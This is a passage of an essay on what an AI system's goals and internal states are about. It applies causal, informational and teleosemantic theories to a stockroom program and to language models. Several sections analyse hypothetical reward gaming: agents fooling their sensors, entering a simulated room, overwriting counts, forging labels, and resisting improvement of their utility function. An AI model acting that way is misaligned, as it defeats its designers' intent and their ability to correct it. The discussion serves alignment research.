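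The gap also appears when the model is wrong. Hibbard imagines an agent that models a pistol on a table as a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head trying to dry its hair. The agent has clearly made a mistake, but this is a mistake only if the "hair dryer" entry in its model is about the thing on the table. Hibbard takes for granted that it is, as most engineers would.

The second copy of the stockroom program runs on an office computer with the same pictures and delivery notes but no shelf. It computes the same scores as the original, including those in the third column. A supporter might say that the copy's goal is also about the shelf in the stockroom, since its pictures come from there, or that the copy has no goal about any shelf. Either answer could be right, but the utility function doesn't determine which. Hibbard's construction determines which of the program's variables the goal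 depends on, but we need some other theory to determine what that variable is about.

### An apricot on a plate

Designers of learning systems face a practical version of this gap. They usually can't set a goal directly on the right variable in a model, so they have to train the system and hope that its goal ends up on that variable.

*Environmental goals*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, describes an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera and a reward from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate. Learning to get the reward is the same as learning to put out apricots until the agent has other ways to get the button pressed. The designers want the goal to be environmental, meaning that it concerns the apricot itself, a hidden cause of what the agent senses.

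To test whether they have succeeded, the designers must give the agent a way to fool its sensors. If the sensory signal and the apricot always occurred together, an agent that reliably put out apricots might still be aiming at the signal. The designers could widen the agent's options in stages, at first giving it an extra signal that marks the fake ways of earning a reward. Later they would remove the extra signal, widen the options again, and see whether the agent used its new abilities to put out apricots. Even if it did, it might only have learned not to tamper with its own sensors. Stronger evidence would be that the agent kept putting out apricots after a stranger tampered with the button.

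Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, try to define such a goal mathematically, with a sandwich in place of the apricot. They assume that the system has learned a model with a very detailed state $S$, and that a person has put a sandwich in the room while the system watched. This gives one state $G$ that certainly contains a sandwich. The system then scores other states by how similar they are to $G$:

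$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2.$$

The function $\varphi$ reduces a state to a short list of numbers, and the goal depends on which differences between states it keeps. Taylor and colleagues consider choosing $\varphi$ to help predict future observations. Suppose the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The immediate observations are the same as with a real sandwich, but moving the camera would reveal the paper, so $\varphi$ is likely to distinguish the two states. Now suppose the system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a virtual room that responds correctly to every action it could take. All its future observations are then the same as with a real sandwich, so $\varphi$ might not distinguish the two states.

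A hidden variable of the model can keep track only of what the system would observe. This is a serious problem for the view that a goal set on a hidden variable is always a goal about the world.

The proposed remedy is to take the past into account. Just before the system enters the virtual room, it can still look around and find no sandwich, so that earlier state must be far from $G$. If $\varphi$ can change only a little at each step, the virtual room must also be far from $G$. For example, if the earlier state is 10 units away and a step covers at most 1 unit, the virtual room is at least 9 units away. But a system could perhaps enter its virtual room in many small steps. Some real changes are also sudden; for example, a delivery takes the stockroom from 40 boxes to 100 in a few minutes. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as worth exploring and say that it still needs formal and empirical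 work.

### Predicting a score and applying one

Even a utility function that scores boxes can produce the wrong behaviour, depending on how the program uses it. Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of agent in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Some predict what reward they will receive and choose the action with the highest prediction. Others judge each plan with their current utility function, without trying to predict what it will return later.

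Suppose the owner installs a routine that takes the program's estimate of the number of boxes on the shelf and returns 10 if the estimate is 100. One program predicts what the routine will return tomorrow. If it hangs the picture or overwrites the count, tomorrow's estimate will be 100 and the routine will return 10, so each of these actions scores 9, while ordering boxes scores 5. Another program predicts the number of boxes tomorrow and runs the routine on that number today. Ordering boxes still scores 5, but the other two actions each score −1. The two programs have the same routine and the same model, but only the second orders boxes.

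To get the result in the third column of the table, the designer needs both a routine that scores boxes and a program that judges plans by applying its present routine to its predictions. If the routine scores pictures instead, the program will still hang the poster, even though it runs today's routine on tomorrow's predicted picture.

In a related result, Hibbard proves that an agent that can replace its own utility function will keep the one it has, because it scores each replacement with that function and so finds none strictly better. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes only for a strict gain. But the designer doesn't always want the agent to keep its old function, which should become more accurate as the agent's model improves. Hibbard notes that the agent might block this improvement because it would judge the change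 by its present, rougher function.

The designer may also not know exactly what the function should be. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this isn't a human goal. In his alternative, as Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns which to weight most heavily. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) develops a similar idea to prevent wireheading (an agent corrupting its own reward). Their agent treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function, which scores states of the environment. In the stockroom, the owner might press a button at closing time if the shelf looked right. The program would use the presses to work out which states of the shelf the owner values, and then aim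 at those states, not at the presses.

According to Taylor and colleagues, this helps relate rewards to a utility function, but the designer still has to specify how the agent represents the state of the world and assign the possible utility functions starting probabilities that will lead the agent to the intended one.

### What the labels are about

An obvious way to teach a program the right goal is to show it examples. Demski considers a system that learns to build bridges from cases people have labelled as bridge-building or not. If the system learns to classify its camera images, it has a reason to play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The trainers can add cases with a television in front of the camera and label them "no bridge", but they can't think of every trick in advance.

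A better plan is for the system to first learn a model of the world without a goal, and then learn to classify states of the *model*. The system might then reject a trick that nobody had thought of, because the trick doesn't involve building a bridge.

Demski objects that the hypothesis "what people labelled a bridge" always fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge" does. Suppose a clerk in the stockroom labels 1,000 past states of the shelf as full or not full and gets three wrong. The hypothesis "the shelf holds 100 boxes" agrees with 997 of the labels, while "the clerk labelled this state full" agrees with all 1,000 and would do so however many mistakes the clerk made.

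More examples don't help the trainers rule out the hypothesis about labels, because they would need a state that the clerk had labelled both "full" and "not full". They could rule out "the camera shows a full shelf" by hanging up a poster of a full shelf and labelling the result "not full".

The two hypotheses can still differ in simplicity. If a learner allows the first hypothesis an error rate of 0.3%, the clerk's labels are about 740 million times as likely under the second. With a prior like Hibbard's, which halves with each extra bit, the first hypothesis is still more probable if its description is at least 30 bits shorter. If the clerk makes no mistakes, the two fit equally well and only the prior can separate them. A small stockroom program may have an entry for boxes but none for the clerk's labelling, in which case it can't express the unwanted hypothesis. A program with a much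 richer model can express both. So learning more about the world could make this problem worse, even though the approach relies on a good model.

This mistake differs from aiming at a reading. The clerk's labels are outside the program, just as the boxes are, so a program that aimed at the labels would have a goal about the world, but the wrong one. It might pursue that goal by forging entries in the label file. As in the dog-or-fox problem, the examples fit more than one candidate for what the goal is about.

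Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up cases. They could consider a stockroom where the shelf holds 100 boxes and no clerk ever labels it. If they call that shelf full, the hypothesis about labels is wrong. But the system would have to explain its hypotheses and made-up cases in terms that people understand, which Demski describes as a large problem of its own.

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to avoid the labels by looking for why a model's outputs are correlated. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where a "glider" is a pattern that travels across the grid. In the stockroom, a camera above the shelf and a scale under it would usually both indicate a full shelf, and the usual reason would be that there were 100 boxes on it. A poster and a sack of sand could produce the same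 readings for a different reason. If a program could distinguish the two reasons within its model, its designers could attach the goal to the first, even if the readings were the same.

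## The view that causes and information fix what a model is about

Two neighbouring stockrooms might have identical shelves with 40 boxes on each. Photographs of the two shelves would look the same, but each would be a photograph of only one shelf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennis Stampe used a similar case in 1977 against theories on which a picture or a thought is about whatever it resembles. In his example, Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and a snapshot is of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. It would still be of Judy if it looked nothing like her.

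Causal theories of content apply this idea to states inside a thinker. The stockroom program's count is about the boxes on its shelf because those boxes make the count change. In Hibbard's example, the agent's variable $r'$ would stand for $r$ because $r$ affects what the agent sees, and what the agent sees affects $r'$. Hibbard's utility function left out this causal connection.

The view needs an extra step to explain what the target is about, since the owner typed in the 100 and no set of 100 boxes caused it. But the program compares the target with the count, so a supporter can say that the target is about whatever the count is about. If the count is about boxes on the shelf, then the goal is to have 100 boxes on the shelf.

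### Carrying information

Many things besides boxes can change the count, including a knock to the camera, so a causal theory has to explain which causes matter. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in a 1981 book that we look at what a signal guarantees. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

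$$\Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1.

Suppose the camera software sends a "box" signal whenever it detects a full box. In one month it sends 100 signals, but 2 of them come from empty cartons with their flaps closed. Given a signal, the probability of a full box is 0.98. By Dretske's definition, none of the signals carries the information that there is a full box, not even the 98 that full boxes caused. A count based on 40 signals is less reliable than a single signal, because if the errors are independent, the probability that all 40 come from full boxes is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%.

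Dretske had three reasons for requiring certainty. Suppose the threshold were a probability of 0.95, and three independent signals each made it 0.98 likely that a particular box was present. Each signal would carry the information that its box was there, but together they wouldn't carry the information that there were three boxes, because $0.98^3$ is only about 0.94. Dretske also thinks that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A, which he calls the xerox principle. With a threshold below certainty, information could disappear as one device copied it from another, even though every copy met the threshold. Finally, he wants information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that they have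 the information that it is.

In *Probability and information*, Suppes thinks that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, but that it doesn't ruin Dretske's general plan. An obvious worry is that nothing ever has a probability of 1. Dretske replies that every measurement takes some conditions as fixed. For example, the spring in a voltmeter could in principle turn to putty, but engineers ignore this when they work out what the needle indicates. He admits that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

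The stockroom owner could perhaps ignore a prankster who has never visited, but not empty cartons that produce 2 of every 100 signals. In Dretske's example, someone sees Jimmy come through the door when it could have been his twin, Johnny. As long as Johnny is a relevant possibility, this person lacks the information that it is Jimmy, however rarely Johnny comes home at that hour.

The deeper problem is that information can't be false, and a better camera wouldn't solve it. After the theft, there are 28 boxes on the shelf, so the count of 40 doesn't carry the information that there are 40. If the count were about only what it carries information about, it could never be wrong about the boxes. Dretske therefore identified the content of a belief with the kind of information that the state came to carry through learning, a step towards his later appeal to function.

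A weaker condition, that a belief is about whatever it is positively correlated with, leaves room for error more directly. Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is obviously possible on this condition. A box is more likely to be present when the "box" signal occurs, so the signal could be about boxes and still be wrong twice in 100. But certain patterns of light are also more likely when the signal occurs, so on this condition it would be about those too.

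### Identical programs in two stockrooms

The best-known argument that outside causes matter is Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet just like Earth, except that its seas and rivers contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H2O. People can't distinguish XYZ from water at normal temperatures and pressures, and the people on Twin Earth call it "water". Someone on Earth and their twin on Twin Earth can be in the same internal state when they think about what they call water, but one is thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't fix what their words refer to.

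The argument relies on the intuition that XYZ isn't water. Someone could reply that "water" covers both liquids, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. It is also hard to see how the two people could be exact internal copies, since human bodies are mostly water.

Neither problem arises for two programs. Suppose one runs in a stockroom in Leeds and an exact copy runs in York, and their cameras deliver identical pictures. Both programs store a count of 40. A thief then takes 12 boxes from the back of the shelf in Leeds. If each count is about the shelf in its own stockroom, the Leeds count is now wrong by 12 and the York count is right, although the two programs are in the same internal state.

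Dretske notes that a thermometer carries information about the room it is in, and not about another room at the same temperature, because only a change in its own room would change the reading. Similarly, a new box at the front of the shelf in Leeds would change the Leeds count but not the York one. Someone who says that neither program is wrong, because the counts are about the pictures, has to treat this real difference between the programs as irrelevant.

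This weakens the inference from identical orders to identical goals in the argument from internal access. On the causal view, the Leeds program orders 60 boxes to fill the shelf in Leeds, and the York program orders 60 to fill the shelf in York, so they have different goals even though they run the same code.

On the causal view, the copy on the office computer, which receives the stockroom's pictures but has no shelf, also has a count that is about the boxes in the stockroom. The boxes make the count change, even if nobody carries out the copy's orders. The copy then has a goal about a shelf that it can't affect. If a computer had generated the pictures instead, the causes would be different, as they are for a brain in a vat.

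Twin Earth supports the view that internal states don't settle reference, but it leaves open which outside causes do. The program's count has several.

### A box, or a box or an empty carton

Suppose that during that month there were 100 full boxes and 20 empty cartons on the shelf. The software sent a signal for 98 of the boxes, missing 2 because of glare, and for the 2 cartons with closed flaps. Given a signal, there is a 98% probability that the object is a box and a 100% probability that it is "a box or an empty carton". If a signal means whatever it indicates most reliably, then this one means "a box or an empty carton". This is the dog-or-fox problem again, and Fodor gave it its usual name, the disjunction problem.

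The problem also arises without mistakes. The count rightly goes up when a clerk scans a delivery note, but it isn't about delivery notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* make a similar point with the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs without giving them any false belief.

One suggestion is to include only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. This may exclude a fox seen at dusk, but not a closed carton, which looks like a box in any light.

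It works better to reverse the probabilities and use how likely each kind of object is to set off the signal. The software sends the signal for 98% of boxes, but for only 100 of the 120 boxes and empty cartons, or 83%. So if the signal is about whatever sets it off most reliably, "box" is a better interpretation than "box or empty carton". Robert Rupert proposed a similar theory in 1999 for terms that refer to natural kinds, such as dogs or gold.

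Fodor's own answer is asymmetric dependence. Its basic idea is that a fox can make someone think "dog" only because dogs can, whereas dogs don't need any help from foxes. For the program, the "box" signal would be about boxes if:

1. It is a law that boxes cause the signal.
2. If anything else causes the signal, it does so only because boxes do, and boxes don't depend on it in the same way.
3. The dependence holds at the time, and isn't just a fact about history.

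The two closed cartons set off the signal because they look like boxes. If boxes no longer set it off, the cartons presumably wouldn't either. But if the supplier printed a red stripe on empty cartons so that the software ignored them, boxes would still set it off. The cartons' effect on the signal therefore depends on the boxes' effect, and not the other way round, so the signal is about boxes and is wrong when a carton sets it off.

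The third condition excludes historical dependence, as in the case of Pavlov's dogs. The bell made the dogs salivate only because food had done so first, but their salivating didn't mean "food".

But we can also break the connection with boxes by printing the stripe on the full boxes instead. Boxes then stop setting off the signal, but closed cartons still do. Or the programmer could make the software ignore plain brown cubes, which would break both connections at once. Neither change makes the connection with cartons depend on the connection with boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty with jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals that people call jade, when nobody could tell them apart.

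The main objection to Fodor's theory is that it is circular, because it explains meaning by dependence and then needs meaning to explain the dependence. His supporters will want to say that the cartons set off the signal only because the program mistakes them for boxes. But the program can make that mistake only if the signal already means "box". If we treat the signal as just an electrical state, it could have many causes that don't depend on boxes. A faulty memory chip, for example, could switch it on even if no box ever had.

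What the programmer wants can make the signal about boxes rather than cartons. The programmer would repair the software if boxes stopped setting off the signal, but would be pleased if cartons stopped setting it off. The signal's aboutness is then derived from the programmer's wants.

### Near and far causes

The boxes affect the count through the reflected light, the pixels and the outlines that an edge detector finds in the pixels. The count varies with all of these intermediate causes too, so why is it about the boxes rather than any of these?

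This is the philosophical version of the question of whether a goal is about the sensor reading or the object. Even if a designer defines the goal using the model's entry for boxes, that entry could be about some complicated pattern in the pixels rather than boxes.

Dretske's definition doesn't single out one link in the chain. He accepts that a sound can carry the information both that the doorbell is ringing and that somebody is pressing the button. If every link worked perfectly, the count would carry information about all of them.

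Asymmetric dependence selects the wrong cause of the signal. Suppose boxes always set off the signal through one pattern in the picture. If the pattern stopped setting off the signal, boxes would stop too. If boxes began to look different, they would no longer set off the signal, but the pattern still would. The connection with boxes therefore depends on the connection with the pattern, and not the other way round, so on this account the signal is about the pattern. Fodor himself discussed this difficulty.

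The month's figures show why probabilities don't help much either.

| What the signal might be about | How often it is there, given the signal | How often the signal comes on, given that it is there |
|---|---|---|
| A box | 98% | 98% |
| A box or an empty carton | 100% | 83% |
| A box-shaped pattern in the picture | 100% | 100% |

The pattern does better than the box in both columns. In the right-hand column this is no accident. Write $S$ for the signal, $P$ for the pattern and $X$ for the box. Because a box affects the signal only through the picture,

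$$\Pr(S \mid X) = \Pr(S \mid P)\Pr(P \mid X) + \Pr(S \mid \neg P)\Pr(\neg P \mid X).$$

Here this is $1 \times 0.98 + 0 \times 0.02 = 0.98$. The box's figure averages the figures with and without the pattern, so it can't be higher than the figure with the pattern. Rupert could exclude the pattern because patterns in pictures aren't a natural kind, but boxes aren't one either.

Roche and Sober examined eight simple theories (two of them equivalent) that use only probabilities to determine which of a state's causes it is about, along with 240 combinations of them. Some of these theories can imply that a belief is about dogs rather than "dogs or foxes at a distance", and some can imply that it is about the dog rather than the pattern on the retina, but none can do both. Roche and Sober did find an odd formula that can do both by comparing the squares of probabilities, but it fails if both alternatives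 make the belief more likely, as dogs and distant foxes presumably do. They conclude that people should keep working on such theories. Their result doesn't apply to theories that add something to the probabilities, such as function.

### Many routes from one object

The example so far has assumed that the boxes always produce the same pattern, which is unrealistic. A box looks different to the camera in morning sun, under evening lamps, or when a clerk has turned it sideways, but a good program keeps the same count. Psychologists call this constancy. It suggests that the count is about the boxes, because they stay the same while the light and the pixels change.

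Dretske (1981) says in *Sensation and Perception* that a computer doesn't really recognise the letter A if it can only match a stored template. It has to respond in the same way to an A in many typefaces, sizes and orientations, which means ignoring most of what it receives. He adds in his *Précis* that the inputs that produce a single response may have no physical property in common, only the information they carry.

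Suppose ten different patterns set off the "box" signal equally often. Given a signal, the probability of a box is still 98%, but the probability of any one pattern is now 10%. The box therefore does much better than each pattern in the left-hand column of the table.

A second sensor adds a different kind of route. Suppose a scale under the shelf registers the weight of a full box for every box, but for only 1 in 20 closed cartons, because somebody has filled that one with rubbish. When the camera and the scale agree, the probability of a box is

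$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.05} \approx 0.999.$$

Errors fall from 2 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. The scale would also reveal a poster, because a poster adds no weight to the shelf. Human perception combines its sources in a similar way. Dretske notes that people often can't tell which way up a thing is from the light reaching their eyes alone, and also need signals about the tilt of their body.

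Asymmetric dependence still fails with the extra routes. If one pattern stops setting off the signal, boxes still set it off through the other nine, so the signal's connection with boxes no longer depends on its connection with any single pattern. But its connection with each pattern doesn't depend on its connection with boxes either, because the pattern would still set off the signal if boxes came to look completely different. The theory requires one basic connection that all the others depend on. There isn't one here, so the theory implies that the signal has no content.

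Roche and Sober reply to the constancy answer itself by pointing out that even if the object is more probable than each near cause, it may not be more probable than all of them joined by "or". Given a signal, the probability of a box is 98%, but the probability of "pattern 1, or pattern 2, or any of the others up to pattern 10" is 100%. With the scale, each item on the list is a pattern paired with a weight. A long enough list of near causes will cover all the routes, however many there are.

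The list seems a poor candidate for what the count is about, because its members have nothing in common except that boxes produce them. Suppose the owner installs new lamps and the program learns to recognise boxes in the new light by checking its pictures against the scale. If the count was about the old list, it is now about a new one, which by luck is also a list of things that boxes produce. It is much more natural to say that the program has learned something about boxes and now keeps track of them better.

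That is a good reason to prefer boxes, but it comes from comparing how much each description explains, not from the probabilities alone. It is also weaker for a program that never learns. The programmer wrote that program's list once, and the list predicts every signal exactly, including those from empty cartons. Boxes explain why the list contains its patterns, but only because the programmer had boxes in mind.

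## The view that learned or evolved functions fix what a model is about

Boxes can explain why a program contains certain patterns even if no programmer had boxes in mind. Suppose a training routine makes small changes to the stockroom program and keeps only those that improve the results. If the routine kept a detector because boxes set it off, boxes are part of the reason the program has that detector.

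Teleosemantics bases content on reasons of this kind. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because the pumping, not the noise, kept their ancestors alive, so the function of a heart is to pump. Philosophers of biology call this the selected-effects view of functions. A heart that has stopped pumping still has its function but fails to perform it. In the same way, a state with the function of tracking boxes is about boxes even when it is wrong about them. After the theft, the count's function is still to match the number of boxes, so it is wrong by 12.

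The same idea applies to goals. A target is about the outcome that the mechanisms using it have the function of producing. If training kept the ordering routine because its orders filled the shelf, the target of 100 is about boxes on the shelf.

### The frog and the fly

When something small and dark moves across a frog's view, certain cells fire and the frog strikes with its tongue. The thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also strike at a pellet, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the cells' signal is wrong in that case.

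Ruth Millikan set out one of the first versions of teleosemantics in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She starts from the mechanisms that use a signal. In the frog, these mechanisms move the tongue and digest the catch, and in the past they did their job only when food was in front of the frog. On her account, the signal is therefore about food, and it is wrong when only a pellet is there.

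Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that evolution kept the mechanism that produces the frog's signal because it responds to things that are small, dark and moving. Nothing in the frog's eye responds to nutritional value. So the signal means roughly that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true of a pellet. A frog that snaps at the pellet is unlucky, but it hasn't misperceived anything.

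The stockroom has a parallel case, the empty carton with its flaps closed.

| What sets off the signal in the frog | What sets off the signal in the stockroom | Millikan: food, or a full box | Neander: a small dark moving thing, or a box-shaped thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | A full box | Right | Right |
| A pellet | A closed empty carton | Wrong | Right |
| A fault in the cells | A fault in the memory chip | Wrong | Wrong |

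Neander's version fits the way neuroscientists explain what these animals do. Jörg-Peter Ewert showed toads a strip of cardboard, which they hunted when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, and mostly ignored when it moved upright. An explanation of this result has to mention the strip's shape and direction of movement, but not food. Millikan's version fits explanations of why the mechanism exists, since a frog that only ever caught pellets would starve. It also fits the case of a shopkeeper, who can't sell empty cartons.

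Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't determine which of these descriptions is correct. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the pond was a fly, frogs that aimed at flies and frogs that aimed at small dark moving things ate about equally well.

Elliott Sober's example of a toy that sorts balls by size answers part of this objection. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. So even when two properties always occur together, it can be that only one of them causes the outcome. The example doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander, though, because both properties have effects in the frog's case. Being small and dark makes the cells fire, and being food keeps the frog alive. Millikan and Neander can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about which of them fixes the content.

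Millikan and Neander do agree that the signal is about something outside the frog, not the pattern on its retina. On Millikan's account, this is because a retinal pattern doesn't feed a frog. Neander needs an extra condition, since the mechanism also responds to retinal patterns. She says that when a system responds to one thing as a means of responding to another, its state is about the second. The frog's visual system responds to the pattern in order to respond to the moving thing, not the other way round. A poster of a full shelf would therefore fool the stockroom program on either account, because there is no box-shaped thing behind the picture.

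### Learning and persistence

The frog inherited its detector, but Dretske based his later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), on learning. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a tone is sounding. Some state in the rat's brain already occurs when there is a tone, but at first this state has no effect on the lever pressing. As the rat learns, the state comes to cause the pressing because it indicates the tone. Dretske says that learning has recruited the state and thereby given it the function of indicating the tone. If the state later occurs without a tone, it misrepresents.

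Dretske gives a similar account of desires. A hungry rat learns only because food rewards it, so its desire is for food. On this account, a program's goal would be about whatever rewarded it during training.

To explain why an animal's internal state is about a far cause rather than a near one, Dretske relied mainly on the fact that an animal can recognise the same thing by many routes and can learn new ones. Where there is only one route, he was willing to accept that the state is about a near cause. Certain bacteria, for example, have tiny internal magnets that pull them down along the Earth's magnetic field, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Millikan thinks that the magnets are about the direction of oxygen-poor water, so the bacteria are misinformed. In a 1986 paper, Dretske suggested that the magnets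 might be about only the local magnetic field, in which case the bacteria are not misinformed.

Shea counts an outcome as a function of a system if the system produces it robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and if some process has stabilised the behaviour because it led to that outcome. The process can be evolution, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own persistence. He also allows functions that come from design. In the stockroom, an owner might try out 20 programs and delete those that let the shelf run low. The remaining programs would persist because they kept the shelf full, even if none of them ever learned anything.

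Shea identifies the content by asking which correlation directly explains how the system achieves such an outcome. The count correlates with both pixels and boxes. The correlation with boxes directly explains how the system achieves a full shelf, while the correlation with pixels helps explain it only because pixels correlate with boxes. So if the stabilised outcome is a full shelf, the count is about boxes.

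### One program rewarded by hand and one by camera

Suppose an owner trains two stockroom programs for 1,000 days each. Both have a camera and a scale under the shelf. A clerk counts the boxes by hand every evening, and the first program gets a reward if there are exactly 100. The second program gets a reward if the camera's software counts exactly 100.

The rewards might differ on some days. Suppose a closed empty carton sits on the shelf on 30 of the 1,000 days, and the camera counts it as a box. On those days, a version of the program that relies on the camera stops ordering at 99 boxes and a carton. It earns a reward from the camera on all 1,000 days but from the clerk on only 970. A version that checks the scale orders one more box, so the camera counts 101. It earns 1,000 rewards from the clerk and 970 from the camera. Training by hand count therefore favours the version that checks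 the scale, and training by camera favours the version that doesn't. The two kinds of training will probably produce programs with different internal variables, and it is easy to say that one program tracks boxes and the other tracks the camera's count.

The case is harder if the two counts never come apart. A simple learning rule changes the program's settings $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x),$$

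where $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the program takes action $a$ given its inputs $x$, $R$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. In words, the rule makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The formula contains $R$ but nothing about where $R$ came from. If the two programs start out the same, make the same random choices and receive the same inputs and rewards every day, they get the same changes and finish with identical settings.

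Even so, a supporter of teleosemantics can say that the same variable has different content in the two programs. In the program trained by hand count, the training routine kept the variable because it matched the boxes on the shelf. In the other, as in Sober's sieve, the routine kept the variable for a different reason: it matched the camera's count, and the routine would have kept it whatever was on the shelf. If somebody hangs a poster in front of each camera, both programs stop ordering, but on this view only the program trained by hand count has made a mistake.

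On this view, no test of the finished programs could distinguish them, since they contain the same code. An inspector would need the training records, including how the owner produced the rewards. Even learning that one program has a goal about boxes wouldn't help the inspector predict its orders, because a function determines what counts as failure, and the program may still fail in every situation that training didn't cover.

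It is also less clear than it seems that the two programs are about different things. The first program's reward depended on the clerk's number, just as the second's depended on the camera's count. If the clerk had misread the shelf, the reward would have followed the clerk's number. So if the second program is about the camera's count because its reward would have followed that count, then the first is about the clerk's number for the same reason. If we instead trace the first program's reward back to the boxes, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't do the same for the second, since the boxes also caused the camera's count during training.

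The owner's purposes could break the tie. The owner paid for both kinds of count to keep the shelf full, and would have replaced either one if customers had started finding it empty. That gives both programs, by design, the function of tracking boxes. The camera-trained program then has two functions that can conflict, one from its training and one from its owner. It could also acquire the second function later. On Shea's account, if the owner renews its licence for several years because the shelf stays full, the program's persistence could make its count about boxes without any change to the code.

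For the frog, this indeterminacy is mostly harmless. In the stockroom, "100 boxes", "a camera count of 100" and "a clerk's number of 100" require different actions once there is a poster or a careless clerk. Function narrows down the candidates, but it may not leave only one when the reward passes through several steps.

### A program copied by chance

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. In Donald Davidson's standard example from 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a human being. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes this "Swampman" as having the same internal organisation as an ordinary person, though neither evolution nor learning has shaped it. It talks about its friends and walks home, but on classical teleosemantics its states aren't about anything.

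In a digital version of the case, a random fault in a blank memory chip happens to write the stockroom program, bit for bit, and somebody connects the chip to the camera and the ordering system. The chance of this is about one in $10^{301}$ even for a program of only 1,000 bits. The program would order 60 boxes when it detected 40, and it would work as well as the original, but it would lack the original's history. An ordinary copy doesn't raise this problem, because somebody copied it from a program that worked, so it inherits that history.

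Many people find it absurd that the accidental program's count isn't about boxes. Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion because they are trying to explain what representations are in the actual world, where such states have histories, and they see no reason why the explanation should match our intuitions about a freak accident. One could likewise say that a lump of tissue that formed in the swamp by chance doesn't have the function of pumping blood, even if it pumps blood, because no past pumping explains why it is there.

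Landau and Keren favour Shea's less severe reply. On this view, Swampman has no settled content at first, but gains it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from the results. The accidental program could do the same if it went on learning. Even if its settings never changed, the owner would keep it because it fills the shelf, and it could acquire functions by persisting in this way.

On the first morning, though, the statement "it believes there are 40 boxes and wants 100" would predict the accidental program's order as accurately as the original's. So content that depends on history doesn't help predict a single order. It does help explain why the original program's count matches the boxes so well, which in the accidental program is a coincidence. Swampman is therefore a serious objection for someone who wants content to explain current behaviour, but not for someone who wants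 it to explain why a system is set up to succeed.

### Functions learned from text

Language models make a good test of the theory because many of them learn only from text, without any contact with the boxes that the word "box" refers to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first version April 2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the vectors (lists of numbers) that these models compute with could be about anything outside language. Their problem is a successor to Harnad's problem about symbols.

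They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing or property in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers reach a shared understanding of what they have said.
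- Epistemic grounding connects a word to entries in a store of knowledge.

Every kind of grounding except referential grounding connects representations with other representations, which doesn't explain how any of them connect to the world. In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this by imagining a brain implant that records everything its wearers see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a ball and the feeling of a kick, but it would still only be predicting recordings. Likewise, a camera alone doesn't make the stockroom program's states about anything more than patterns of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model with image inputs still needs the right learning history for its states to be about things in the world.

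On this view, a state must meet two conditions to be referentially grounded. It must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, which may be long and indirect. A history of selection must also have given it the function of carrying that information.

One view is that language models meet the causal condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. On this view, a language model is connected to uranium in the same way, through testimony.

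The condition about selection is harder to meet, because these models' immediate task is to predict the next piece of text, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is adjusted to score well on those predictions. An answer about the height of a mountain succeeds only if the mountain is that high. So training preserves the internal states that help produce true answers because they carry information about the world, and when the model gives a false answer, it misrepresents the world.

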